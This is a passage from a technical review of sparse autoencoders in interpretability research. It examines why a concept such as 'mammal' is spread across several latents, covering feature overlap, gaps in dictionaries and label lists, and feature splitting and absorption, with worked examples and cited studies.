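*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) turned Park's geometry into a condition on dictionaries. A dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while directions at the same level may overlap. The condition applies to the separate parts, such as *mammal* and *dog*, not to their sums. *Dog* and *cat* could have a cosine of 0.3, perhaps because both are common pets, but both would have to be perpendicular to *mammal*.

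An ordinary encoder computes all its scores from the same input at once, so overlap between *dog* and *cat* can mislead it. Costa and colleagues replaced this encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that picks one latent at a time:

1. Set the residual, the part of the input still to be explained, to the whole activation vector.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction, and select the latent with the largest one.
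3. Add this dot product to the latent's activation, and subtract the same amount of its direction from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the residual is small enough or the number of steps reaches a limit.

Suppose the dictionary contains *mammal*, *dog* and *cat*, and the *dog* and *cat* directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Text about dogs gives the three directions scores of 1, 1 and 0.3. An ordinary encoder with these directions would activate the cat latent at 0.3 unless its bias prevented this. Matching pursuit selects *mammal* and subtracts it, then does the same with *dog*. Nothing remains, so the cat latent's score is 0. After every step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just selected, and it never gets longer.

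Costa and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 20 known features in 20 dimensions. Eleven features were top-level, and three of these had three children each. A child could be present only when its parent was. In the simplest version, all 20 directions were perpendicular, so there was no crowding or overlap. Yet the ordinary L1 sparse autoencoder and BatchTopK, a TopK variant that sets its limit over a whole batch of inputs, both learned child directions that contained part of the parent. Their parent latents also activated too weakly whenever a child was present. The right latents were active on the right inputs, so a test that checked only which latents were active would have missed the problem.

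Matching pursuit recovered all the directions and activations exactly, and did so again when features at the same level had a cosine similarity of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the overlaps only partly. At 0.9 it kept the parents separate from the children but did not recover the similarity among the children.

However, the sparse autoencoders in the comparison differed in more than their encoders. Training held the others to an average of 1.36 active latents, the true value for the data. Matching pursuit had no such target and continued until the residual's length was below 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing. Because the strengths of parent and child varied independently, around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a single latent for their sum would usually leave a residual well above 0.05, and matching pursuit would still have to add another latent. Its success may therefore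 be partly due to weaker pressure for sparsity as well as to picking latents one at a time.

With real models, Costa and colleagues had no true directions to compare against. On four image models, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better than the other methods with the same number of active latents. They also used the Babel function to measure overlap, which is the largest total of absolute cosines between one direction and a group of others. The matching pursuit dictionaries had more overlap overall than the ordinary dictionaries, but less among latents active on the same input. The pattern was the same in a small language model trained on children's stories.

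In CLIP's shared space of images and captions, most latents in ordinary sparse autoencoders responded either to images or to captions, so a concept such as "zebra" could have one latent for pictures of zebras and another for the word. A matching pursuit encoder produced many more latents that responded to both, which suggests the choice of encoder can affect how many latents a concept matches.

However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents are correct. In the much more crowded data of *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit used the small accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstructions without learning the true features. Crowding may therefore harm this flexible encoder more than simpler ones. Costa and colleagues present the method as a tool for studying hierarchies and warn that it may work poorly on other kinds of structure.

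### Overlap as cause or result

The features in the artificial data were perpendicular, but the learned directions still overlapped, which is a problem for the first explanation. The four-direction example shows how this can happen. One dictionary has the perpendicular directions *mammal*, *dog*, *cat* and *whale*. Another has *mammal*, *mammal* + *dog*, *mammal* + *cat* and *mammal* + *whale*, all scaled to length one, and the cosine between any two of them is 0.5 or 0.71. Both dictionaries reconstruct all four kinds of text exactly. The overlap in the second comes from how it divides the concept.

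Changing the encoder does not settle which division is right. Given the second dictionary and a dog text, matching pursuit selects *mammal* + *dog* first because it scores 1.41, while *mammal* scores only 1. Nothing is then left to reconstruct, so the mammal latent does not activate.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also found that sparse autoencoders can learn overlapping directions for features whose true directions are perpendicular. The autoencoders mixed two features when the features tended to occur together and L0 was too low. Adding small overlaps between the true directions made the results somewhat noisier, but the mixing followed the same pattern, which suggests that correlation and sparsity mattered more here than crowding.

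A concept can be scattered even when the directions don't overlap. The neurons in Olah's coloured-shape code have perpendicular axes, yet "red" is spread over several of them. Overlap also doesn't always cause scattering, since a ReLU can recover each of the three features at 120° when that feature occurs alone.

A defender of the explanation can answer that the example makes *mammal* and *dog* perpendicular by choice, whereas nobody knows the underlying directions in a trained network. The network may have similar vectors for "dog" and "cat", as the co-occurrence account suggests, and no separate "mammal" part. The overlap would then exist before any dictionary divides the activations. Park's relation fails without whitening, so parents and the specific parts of their children may also overlap in the space where sparse autoencoders work.

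The defender can also point out that shared content makes the second dictionary possible. If dog text did not contain *mammal*, a latent for *mammal* + *dog* would be useless. I think this is right, but it shows only that overlap is necessary for scattered matches, not that it fully explains them. The shared part could go into one latent or into several, and the cosines alone do not determine which. Some researchers penalise overlap between decoder directions during training, which tests the explanation more directly.

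A simpler check is to estimate the direction of "mammal" with a linear probe, remove it from the decoder directions of the dog and cat latents, and compare what remains. In the four-direction example, the latents' cosine falls from 0.5 to 0, so "mammal" accounts for all of the overlap. If the directions *dog* and *cat* had a cosine of 0.3, the latents' cosine would fall only from 0.65 to 0.3, and the remaining overlap would have to come from something else the two share, such as being pets.

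## Second explanation: the dictionary or the list of labels is incomplete

A search for "mammal" may also return several partial matches because the dictionary or the list of labels is incomplete. The dictionary may have no latent for mammals in general, so the search returns the latents for dogs, cats and whales instead. Or the latent may exist, but whoever names the latents has no suitable word for it and chooses the nearest available one. Adding words to the list can help only with the labeling problem, while a missing latent requires a change to the dictionary. "Coverage" can therefore mean either the share of concepts that have a latent in the dictionary or the share that have a word in the list of labels.

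### A dictionary without a mammal latent

Suppose a dictionary for the four-direction example has only three latents, with the directions *mammal* + *dog*, *mammal* + *cat* and *mammal* + *whale*, each of length one. As before, it reconstructs the dog, cat and whale texts exactly, but no combination of the three reproduces *mammal*, the vector for general text. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three the same activation a. The squared error is then

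(1 − 3a/√2)² + 3(a/√2)² = 1 − 3√2a + 6a²

The error is lowest at a = √2/4, or about 0.35, where it is 0.25. The three latents therefore capture 75% of the vector's squared length. Their sum is (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so the reconstruction contains too little *mammal* and some *dog*, *cat* and *whale* that were not in the input.

One of these latents would capture 50% and two would capture 67%. In general, n such latents capture n/(n + 1). A dictionary with latents for 40 kinds of mammal could therefore reconstruct "mammal" almost perfectly without a latent for it, but only by activating all 40. An L1 penalty weakens the three activations equally (to 0.30 if λ = 0.2), while a TopK rule with k = 1 would keep only one.

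This pattern is easy to recognise because dog text activates only the dog latent, at 1.41, while general text activates all three latents at a quarter of that strength. If the four kinds of text are equally common, each latent is active on half of the mammal texts, so its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

A small dictionary may well leave out the general latent. The error on each general text is then 0.25. If the dictionary kept *mammal* and left out the dog latent, the error on each dog text would be 1. Leaving out the general latent is therefore better for reconstruction unless general texts are more than four times as common as dog texts.

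### How often a concept occurs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) give the best-known evidence that dictionaries miss concepts. They trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. To find a latent for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name many streets in them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

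Templeton and colleagues then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Concepts whose names occurred more often in the training text were more likely to have a latent. A concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The number of working latents can be much smaller than the dictionary's width. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working latents. The researchers would expect to need about a billion working latents to find one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

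These results are more informative about "dog" or "whale" than about "mammal". The researchers counted how often a word occurred, and "mammal" is a rarer word than "dog". But every text about dogs is also about a mammal, so the category "mammal" is at least as common as all its kinds together. The frequency rule could therefore predict that "mammal" gets a latent later than "dog" if we count words, or earlier if we count texts about any mammal. The human raters also accepted latents for a subset of the concept, so a dog latent might have counted as coverage of "mammal".

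Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether frequency affected the model or the dictionary, because the dictionaries' training text resembled Claude's own. Shi and colleagues review a later experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that used no language model, only artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and dictionaries with 3,200 latents. When some features were much more frequent than others, two common types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the feature directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Uneven frequency in a dictionary's own training data can therefore make it miss rarer features, even when it has as many latents as there are features. However, the features were very crowded, with a typical cosine of 0.1 between them, and another type of sparse autoencoder recovered 43% of the directions.

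The choice of training text can also cause gaps. A dictionary trained mostly on computer code might lack a whale latent, however wide it was. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat the choice of text as a separate cause of failure and cite work in which specialised sampling and a modified training objective improved access to rare concepts.

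### Missing latents and missing information

A model can represent a concept even when the dictionary has no latent for it. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Karvonen and colleagues on a model trained to predict chess moves. For properties of the board, such as which piece is on which square, the best dictionaries had a coverage score of 0.48, while linear probes scored 0.98. Dictionaries trained on an untrained model scored 0.11. Most of the gap between the dictionaries and the probes comes from the dictionaries, since the probes recovered the properties from the same activations. The probes were less accurate on 6 of 15 more abstract strategic concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on those same 6. In such cases the model itself may represent the concept poorly.

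The dictionary may also express the concept through a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues give an example in which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. Each latent would partially match the city, but neither would represent a kind of New York City in the way that "dog" represents a kind of mammal.

Coverage figures also depend heavily on the threshold. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies vectors that describe places on Earth, and counts a class of place as covered if at least one unit distinguishes it with a score of 0.60 or more, where 0.5 is chance. The original vectors covered 151 of 159 classes, the trained sparse autoencoders covered between 111 and 146, and an untrained random dictionary covered 120. At a threshold of 0.65, the random dictionary covered only 88, while a trained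 dictionary of the same size covered 116. A lenient threshold can make even an untrained dictionary look fairly complete.

### Differences between training runs

Whether a dictionary contains a particular latent can depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only these weights. They matched the latents in each pair one to one, by encoder direction and by decoder direction, to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

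Runs shared 42% of their latents for Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had only the second dictionary might conclude that the model had no unit for such abbreviations.

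Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents tended to appear in every run, which suggests that a latent for a common category should be fairly stable. But runs with wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, so widening a dictionary does not make separate runs converge on one list. Separate runs also agreed more when the sparse autoencoders used an L1 penalty than when they used TopK.

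A latent found in only one run may carry information that the other run also captures. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and mostly responded to rare surface forms. As a group, these latents occupied similar subspaces from run to run, so the runs had often divided the same information differently. But latents with a cosine of 0.7 can still differ in ways that matter for "mammal". The directions *dog* and *mammal* + *dog* have a cosine of 0.71, so two runs could appear to share a dog latent when only one run's latent includes *mammal*.

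A simple check is therefore to train the autoencoder several times. If only some runs produce a latent for mammals in general, its absence from one dictionary is weak evidence about the model.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

A feature without its own latent can also distort the latents that do exist. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed this with a single latent and two perpendicular features, a parent and a child. The parent was present in 25% of inputs, and the child in a fifth of those. Ideally the latent would represent only the parent, but its direction contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. This distortion, called feature hedging, happens because squared error is lower when the latent reconstructs both features roughly than when it reconstructs one perfectly and ignores the other.

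The same thing happens in the four-direction example if the four kinds of text are equally common, the dictionary has one latent and the shared offset b is zero. The best direction is then *mammal* plus 0.26 each of *dog*, *cat* and *whale*. It gives an average squared error of 0.55, compared with 0.75 for a pure *mammal* latent. The latent is active on every mammal text, so it has perfect recall, but its cosine with *mammal* is only 0.91.

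A stronger L1 penalty did not stop the latent from mixing parent and child, because the mixed latent is active no more often than a pure one. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. If two features tended to occur together, the latent mixed them unless the penalty was high enough. If they tended to occur apart, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature. When the features were independent, the latent was correct and the missing feature ended up in the offset.

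To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and continued training. An old latent that had carried part of a feature should lose that part from its decoder direction once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected by chance. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536.

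In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to respond to CSS files, which control how web pages look. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in links to such files. The old latent had apparently been representing part of the narrower CSS concept.

If the dictionary has no "mammal" latent, hedging could produce several partial matches. Latents for dogs, pets and zoos represent things that tend to occur with mammals, so each could take on part of the missing direction. A search by cosine would then find all of them. Shi and colleagues point out, however, that a latent that merges two features is an error only if the model keeps them separate.

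### Naming latents from a list of words

The list of labels can also be incomplete. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) give an example of naming from a word list. They trained a version of CLIP whose own 55,296 output units are sparse, instead of using a sparse autoencoder. To name these units, they combined the first word from each set of synonyms in WordNet with the 20,000 most common English words, for a list of 98,619. They then ran every word through the model and looked at which words activated each unit most strongly.

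This worked well for units such as "dog" and "cat", which responded to photographs, logos and written words. Other units were harder to name. One responded to pictures of British money, buildings and food, but its top words were mostly names of cities. Qin and colleagues called it "British", which fits the pictures better than any one city's name would. They gave a double name to another unit, which responded to both dog roses and rose hips.

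In the four-direction example, changing the list of labels can create or hide matches even if the dictionary stays the same. Suppose the dictionary's latents have the directions *mammal*, *mammal* + *dog*, *mammal* + *cat* and *mammal* + *whale*, and each gets the word whose vector is closest. If the list contains "mammal" but no names for particular kinds of mammal, all four latents get the label "mammal". If the list contains "dog", "cat" and "whale" but not "mammal", the general latent is equally close to all three words, with a cosine of 0.71. It gets one of them more or less by chance, and a search for "mammal" finds nothing.

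A list of 98,619 words probably includes "mammal" and "dog". It is more likely to lack a word for a narrower concept, such as mammals as prey or mammals in children's stories. If a dictionary had a latent for each of these, a program that labels latents with single words might call them all "mammal". Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test for "descriptive collision", which checks whether an explanation of one latent also fits unrelated ones. If it does, latents with the same label may represent quite different things.

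### The limits of human vocabulary

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that choosing a different list of existing words would not solve the problem. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, even where the concepts seem to match. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that the machine's concept of sentiment probably differs from ours. They think researchers should invent words for machine concepts, at a level of detail that makes the words useful in many situations.

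Their best evidence that machines can have concepts without human names comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. The concepts were new to the players, who were able to learn them.

Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to explain the idea every time, and could not easily form words such as "houseboat". This is a good argument for new words, but it weakens the second meaning as an explanation of scattered matches. If a longer description would distinguish three latents that are all labelled "mammal", the fault is in the labelling method rather than in human language.

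### Gemma Scope labels for animal words

One small test compared machine-written labels with a simple hierarchy of animals. It used 111 sentences such as "The dog is a mammal" and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. For each animal word, the test took the five most active latents from a dictionary of about 16,000 at the last layer of the 2B model. A pattern-matching program then sorted the latents' 555 labels.

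| What the label mentioned | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| Animals in general | 78 |
| The animal's class, such as mammals | 7 |
| The particular animal | 7 |
| The animal's name as a word | 2 |
| None of these | 461 |

So 83% of the labels had no recognised connection to the animal, and only about 1% named its class. For the most active latent, 98 of 111 labels were unrelated, a higher share than for the others.

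The program was crude and would have missed a label such as "equine" for a horse. Word order matters more, because Gemma processes text from left to right. At "dog", it has not yet processed "mammal" and may not represent the category strongly. The last layer also mainly helps predict the next word, here "is", so many of its most active latents may have little to do with animals.

Either meaning of incomplete vocabulary could explain the result. The dictionary may have no mammal latent, or it may have one with a bad label. A correctly labelled mammal latent may also exist but have been inactive or only sixth in strength. Running the word "mammal" through the model, then tracking its most active latents across the animal sentences, would help separate these possibilities without relying on labels.

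### A parent latent that exists but stays silent

The two meanings predict different observations, but neither explains the last row below.

| Observation | Missing latent | Missing word |
|---|---|---|
| General text about mammals weakly activates the dog, cat and whale latents together | Explains it | Does not explain it |
| A probe reads "mammal" well, but no latent is active on the right texts | Explains it | Does not explain it |
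| Several latents have the label "mammal" but are active on unrelated kinds of text | Explains it only in part | Explains it |
| A mammal latent is active on general text but silent on dog text | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |

The GPT-2 dictionary seems to be a case of the last kind. Its mammals latent exists but is apparently inactive on many texts about particular mammals, and a new label would not change that. Hedging does not explain this inactivity, because it makes a parent latent respond more strongly to its children. In the single-latent example above, the mixed latent has an activation of 0.91 on general text and 1.15 on dog text. A wider dictionary might not solve the problem either, since Chanin and colleagues note that this kind of inactivity, known as feature absorption, gets worse as width increases.

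Both kinds of gap could still occur together. The latent labelled "mammals" might represent something narrower, such as zoological writing about mammals as a group. It would then correctly be inactive on a story about a dog, and the dictionary would have no latent for the broad category. Texts about a mammal too rare to have its own latent, perhaps a tapir, could help to settle this. A latent for zoological writing should also be inactive on an ordinary story about a tapir. If the latent instead represents mammals in general, and is inactive on the dog story only because a more specific latent is active in its place, it should be active on the tapir story.

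## Third explanation: sparse training divides broad concepts

A sparse autoencoder can lower its training loss by learning a mammal latent that does not activate on text about dogs. If "mammal" and "dog" have one latent each, dog text activates both, and sparse training penalises this. A single latent for the combination can reconstruct the same activation vector with a smaller penalty. On this explanation, a concept can be split across several latents even if the feature directions are perpendicular and the dictionary is large enough to include them all.

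### The cost of representing dog text

Two dictionaries from the four-direction example rebuild every text exactly but have different sparsity penalties. The "separate" one has the directions *mammal*, *dog*, *cat* and *whale*. The "combined" one has *mammal* and the three sums, such as *mammal* + *dog*, all scaled to length one.

| | Separate | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on dog text | 2 | 1 |
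| Total activation on dog text | 2 | 1.41 |
| L0, if the four kinds of text are equally common | 1.75 | 1 |
| Average total activation | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| Recall of the mammal latent for "mammal" | 1 | 0.25 |

With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2, the loss on dog text is 0.38 for the separate dictionary and 0.27 for the combined one. The combined dictionary also reconstructs the text slightly better, because the penalty shrinks one activation instead of two. Under a TopK rule with k = 1, the difference is larger. The separate dictionary has to leave out either *mammal* or *dog*, which gives an error of 1, while the combined one makes no error.

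If the shared offset b is zero, no other dictionary can reconstruct exactly with a lower total activation than the combined dictionary. When decoder directions have length one, the total activation is at least the length of the vector they rebuild, just as no route between two points is shorter than a straight line. The combined dictionary reaches this minimum on all four kinds of text.

An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern if the mammal latent's encoder direction is *mammal* − *dog* − *cat* − *whale*. The latent then scores 1 on text about mammals in general and 0 on text about any of the three animals. As a classifier for "mammal", it has an F1 of only 0.4, the same as the dog, cat and whale latents. A search by F1 therefore finds four equally partial matches, even though the mammal latent has exactly the right decoder direction.

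### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, narrower latents replace a broad one. Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. A larger dictionary had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains, but it does not activate where a narrower latent already represents the broad concept.

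*Tree SAE* (2026) illustrates splitting with a dictionary that has latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. It illustrates absorption with a latent for female names that does not activate on "Lily" because another latent detects only that name. In the four-direction example, splitting would leave only the dog, cat and whale latents. Absorption would leave the combined dictionary, but its mammal latent would activate only on text about mammals in general.

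Chanin and colleagues, who named absorption, do not consider splitting a serious problem in itself. Someone looking for "starts with L" can find and use both the latent for the capital letter and the one for the lower-case letter. Absorption is harder to notice, because every input that activates the broad latent fits its label. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate a "mammal" latent would see a mammal each time and would not learn that the latent misses dogs.

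When a concept is split across several latents, the latents need not match natural subcategories. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two true features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues also found a simple binary property spread over at least ten latents, which were active on small sets of prompts with no obvious shared meaning. Finding several latents is therefore weak evidence that the model has several features.

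### Latents for combinations of features

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, gave an early version of the sparsity argument for features that often occur together but can also occur alone. Suppose there are three features and three latents, and features 1 and 2 are common. With one latent per feature, two latents are active whenever features 1 and 2 occur together. The dictionary could instead have one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for their combination. This code is sparser, but it leaves no latent for feature 3.

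The penalty and the frequency of the features determine which dictionary has the lower loss. If the features are perpendicular and have strength 1, and λ is 0.2, the combination latent lowers the loss by 0.11 whenever features 1 and 2 occur together and raises it by 0.81 whenever feature 3 occurs by itself. The dictionary with the combination latent therefore has the lower loss if features 1 and 2 occur together at least 7.6 times as often as feature 3 occurs by itself. With λ = 0.05, they would have to occur together about 33 times as often.

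Till doubts that any penalty weight would solve the problem, because lowering the weight also reduces the sparsity that makes latents interpretable. Adding latents might not help either. If features 1 and 2 occur in varying proportions, the additional latents may represent more combinations of the two instead of feature 3.

Bricken and colleagues found that their dictionary with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose. In their dictionary with 16,384, one latent responded to "the" in complex analysis and another to "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model's own features might be even more specific. Till suggests instead that the model may have one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and that wider dictionaries have room for more combinations. Latents for these combinations would have similar directions because they all include the feature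 for "the".

A reader commenting on the essay reported a small trained example that supports the argument. The true features were all perpendicular, yet no latent matched just one of them.

When concepts form a hierarchy, a sparse autoencoder can represent their combination without a wider dictionary. In Till's example, the combination needs an additional latent because features 1 and 2 also occur alone. But *dog* never occurs without *mammal*, so no input requires a pure dog latent, and that latent can represent *mammal* + *dog* instead.

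### Independent and nested features

Chanin and colleagues tested this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. A sparse autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four features when they occurred independently.

The researchers then allowed feature 1 to occur only together with feature 0, while keeping its overall frequency at 5%. The latent for feature 1 now had a decoder direction that combined features 0 and 1. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but did not activate when feature 1 was present. The latents for features 2 and 3 did not change. The number of latents, the feature directions and the frequencies were the same in both experiments, so making feature 1 occur only with feature 0 must have caused the absorption.

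Features in a real model vary in strength. When the researchers varied the strength of feature 0, the parent, its latent often became weak instead of silent:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers imply that the child latent supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent latent adds the rest. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. Partial absorption would also explain why parent latents in Costa and colleagues' artificial data were active on the right inputs but too weakly. The measured recall of such a latent depends on the threshold for counting it as active. At a threshold of zero, the parent latent still counts as active in the second and third rows, but at 0.25 it does not.

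The nesting does not have to be perfect. When 5% of the child's occurrences lacked the parent, the parent latent still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK sparse autoencoder, which limits the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. Using one latent instead of two leaves room for another within that limit, which improves the reconstruction.

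### A proof that absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption reduces the L1 penalty without harming reconstruction. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). In terms of the running example, the two latents are:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | *mammal* − δ *dog* | *mammal* |
| Dog | *dog* | *dog* + δ *mammal* |

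On general text, the mammal latent has an activation of 1 and the dog latent is silent. On dog text, their activations are 1 − δ and 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ) *mammal* + (*dog* + δ *mammal*) = *mammal* + *dog*

This is exact for every δ. The total activation on dog text is 2 − δ, so the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases.

At full absorption the total is 1 instead of the 1.41 in the earlier table, because the proof allows the dog latent's decoder direction to be longer than one. With the direction scaled back to length one, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion still holds under the usual constraint.

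Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this one family of solutions and does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The minimum-length argument shows this for the four-direction example, but a real dictionary has far too few latents to assign one to every combination.

Training could also settle on a solution with absorption even when a better solution exists. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that hierarchies produce absorption patterns that are partial minima. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss, as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features.

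### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using spelling, where the correct labels are certain. Every word implies its first letter, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". Each prompt lists a few words with their first letters and ends with a new word, such as "dog", for which the model should answer "D". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word, then looked for a matching latent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

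The latents did worse than the probes in every dictionary. They tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But no single level of sparsity suited every letter, because rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

Low recall could have other causes, so the researchers examined the word "short", which activated its own latent instead of the "starts with S" latent. Ablating the "short" latent had changed the score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 points. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, the effect nearly vanished. The "short" latent therefore influenced the spelling through the part of its direction that it shared with "starts with S".

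### How often absorption occurs

The absorption score applies the same reasoning to many words:

1. Use k-sparse probing to find the main latents for a letter, including any that have split.
2. Collect the words on which all these latents are silent although the probe recognises the letter.
3. Estimate how much ablating each latent changes the model's answer.
4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
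5. Divide the number of cases by the number of words with that letter that the probe recognises.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it, and average rates reached about 0.35. The rates varied widely between letters. They also found absorption in dictionaries they trained with an L1 penalty or TopK for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

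The score probably misses some cases, because it does not count a main latent that is only weakened or a parent direction that several latents share. It also stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. By that layer, the model has already moved the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, so ablation at the word has little effect.

On the other hand, Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the score indicates absorption where there is none, and that its three thresholds are set by hand. Chanin and colleagues expect other reasonable thresholds, such as any gap between 0.5 and 3 in step 4, to give similar results. A larger uncertainty is that all these rates concern spelling. A first letter has very many children with little else in common, so the rate for a category such as "mammal" could be quite different.

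### When a single broad latent is cheaper

Stronger sparsity pressure does not always favour narrow latents. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out when one parent latent gives a lower loss than several child latents. In its model, each mammal in a text adds *mammal* plus a part specific to that mammal, with strength α. A text about k different mammals therefore adds *mammal* k times. Each active latent carries a fixed penalty of λ.

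With one latent per kind of mammal, the reconstruction is exact and the cost is λk. With only a mammal latent, the cost is λ plus an error of α²k from the missing specific parts. The mammal latent is at least as cheap if

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

If α is 1, the threshold is 2 for a text about two mammals, 1.5 for three, and close to 1 for many. For a text about one mammal, such as a dog, the mammal latent never gives a lower loss, because each option uses one latent and only the dog latent also captures *dog*. A high penalty could therefore favour a general latent on a list of zoo animals, but not on a story about one dog.

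Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, although it is nearly the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues describe. The parent latent replaces the children instead of turning off when they are active. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues distinguish these two meanings from each other and from a third, which concerns only whether a child latent is active on a particular input.

Direct cost comparisons on artificial data agreed with the formula to within 15% in all 30 settings. Trained TopK sparse autoencoders matched the formula in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary kept a parent latent along with latents for the specific parts, a mixture the formula does not cover. In Pythia-160M, the decoder directions for families of related words showed the predicted pattern. But the typical change in the model's output was the same whether a parent direction or a child direction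 was added to its activations, so the tests do not identify one parent latent.

### Dorrell's optimality condition

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a more general result about nested latents. It uses the usual L1 objective, with decoder directions of length one and no negative activations, but leaves out the encoder, so the activations for each input can take whatever allowed values give the lowest loss.

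His condition concerns the inputs on which a given latent is silent. On those inputs, the other latents must still be active enough. The less the two decoder directions align, the more active the other latent must be. For two latents p and c that are both silent on at least one input, the condition is

1 − cos θ ≤ the largest value of a_c / mean(a_c) on inputs where a_p = 0

Here θ is the angle between the decoder directions, and a_p and a_c are the activations of latents p and c. Let p be a mammal latent that is active on all mammal text, and c a dog latent. The dog latent is never active when the mammal latent is inactive, so the right-hand side is zero. The condition can then hold only if cos θ = 1, meaning the two directions are identical. At any other angle, the two latents cannot both belong to an optimal dictionary.

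A small change to the dictionary shows why:

1. On each dog text, lower the mammal latent's activation by a small fraction ε of the dog latent's activation.
2. Add ε times the mammal latent's decoder direction to that of the dog latent, so that the reconstruction stays the same.
3. Scale the dog latent's decoder direction back to length one, which raises its activation by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ.

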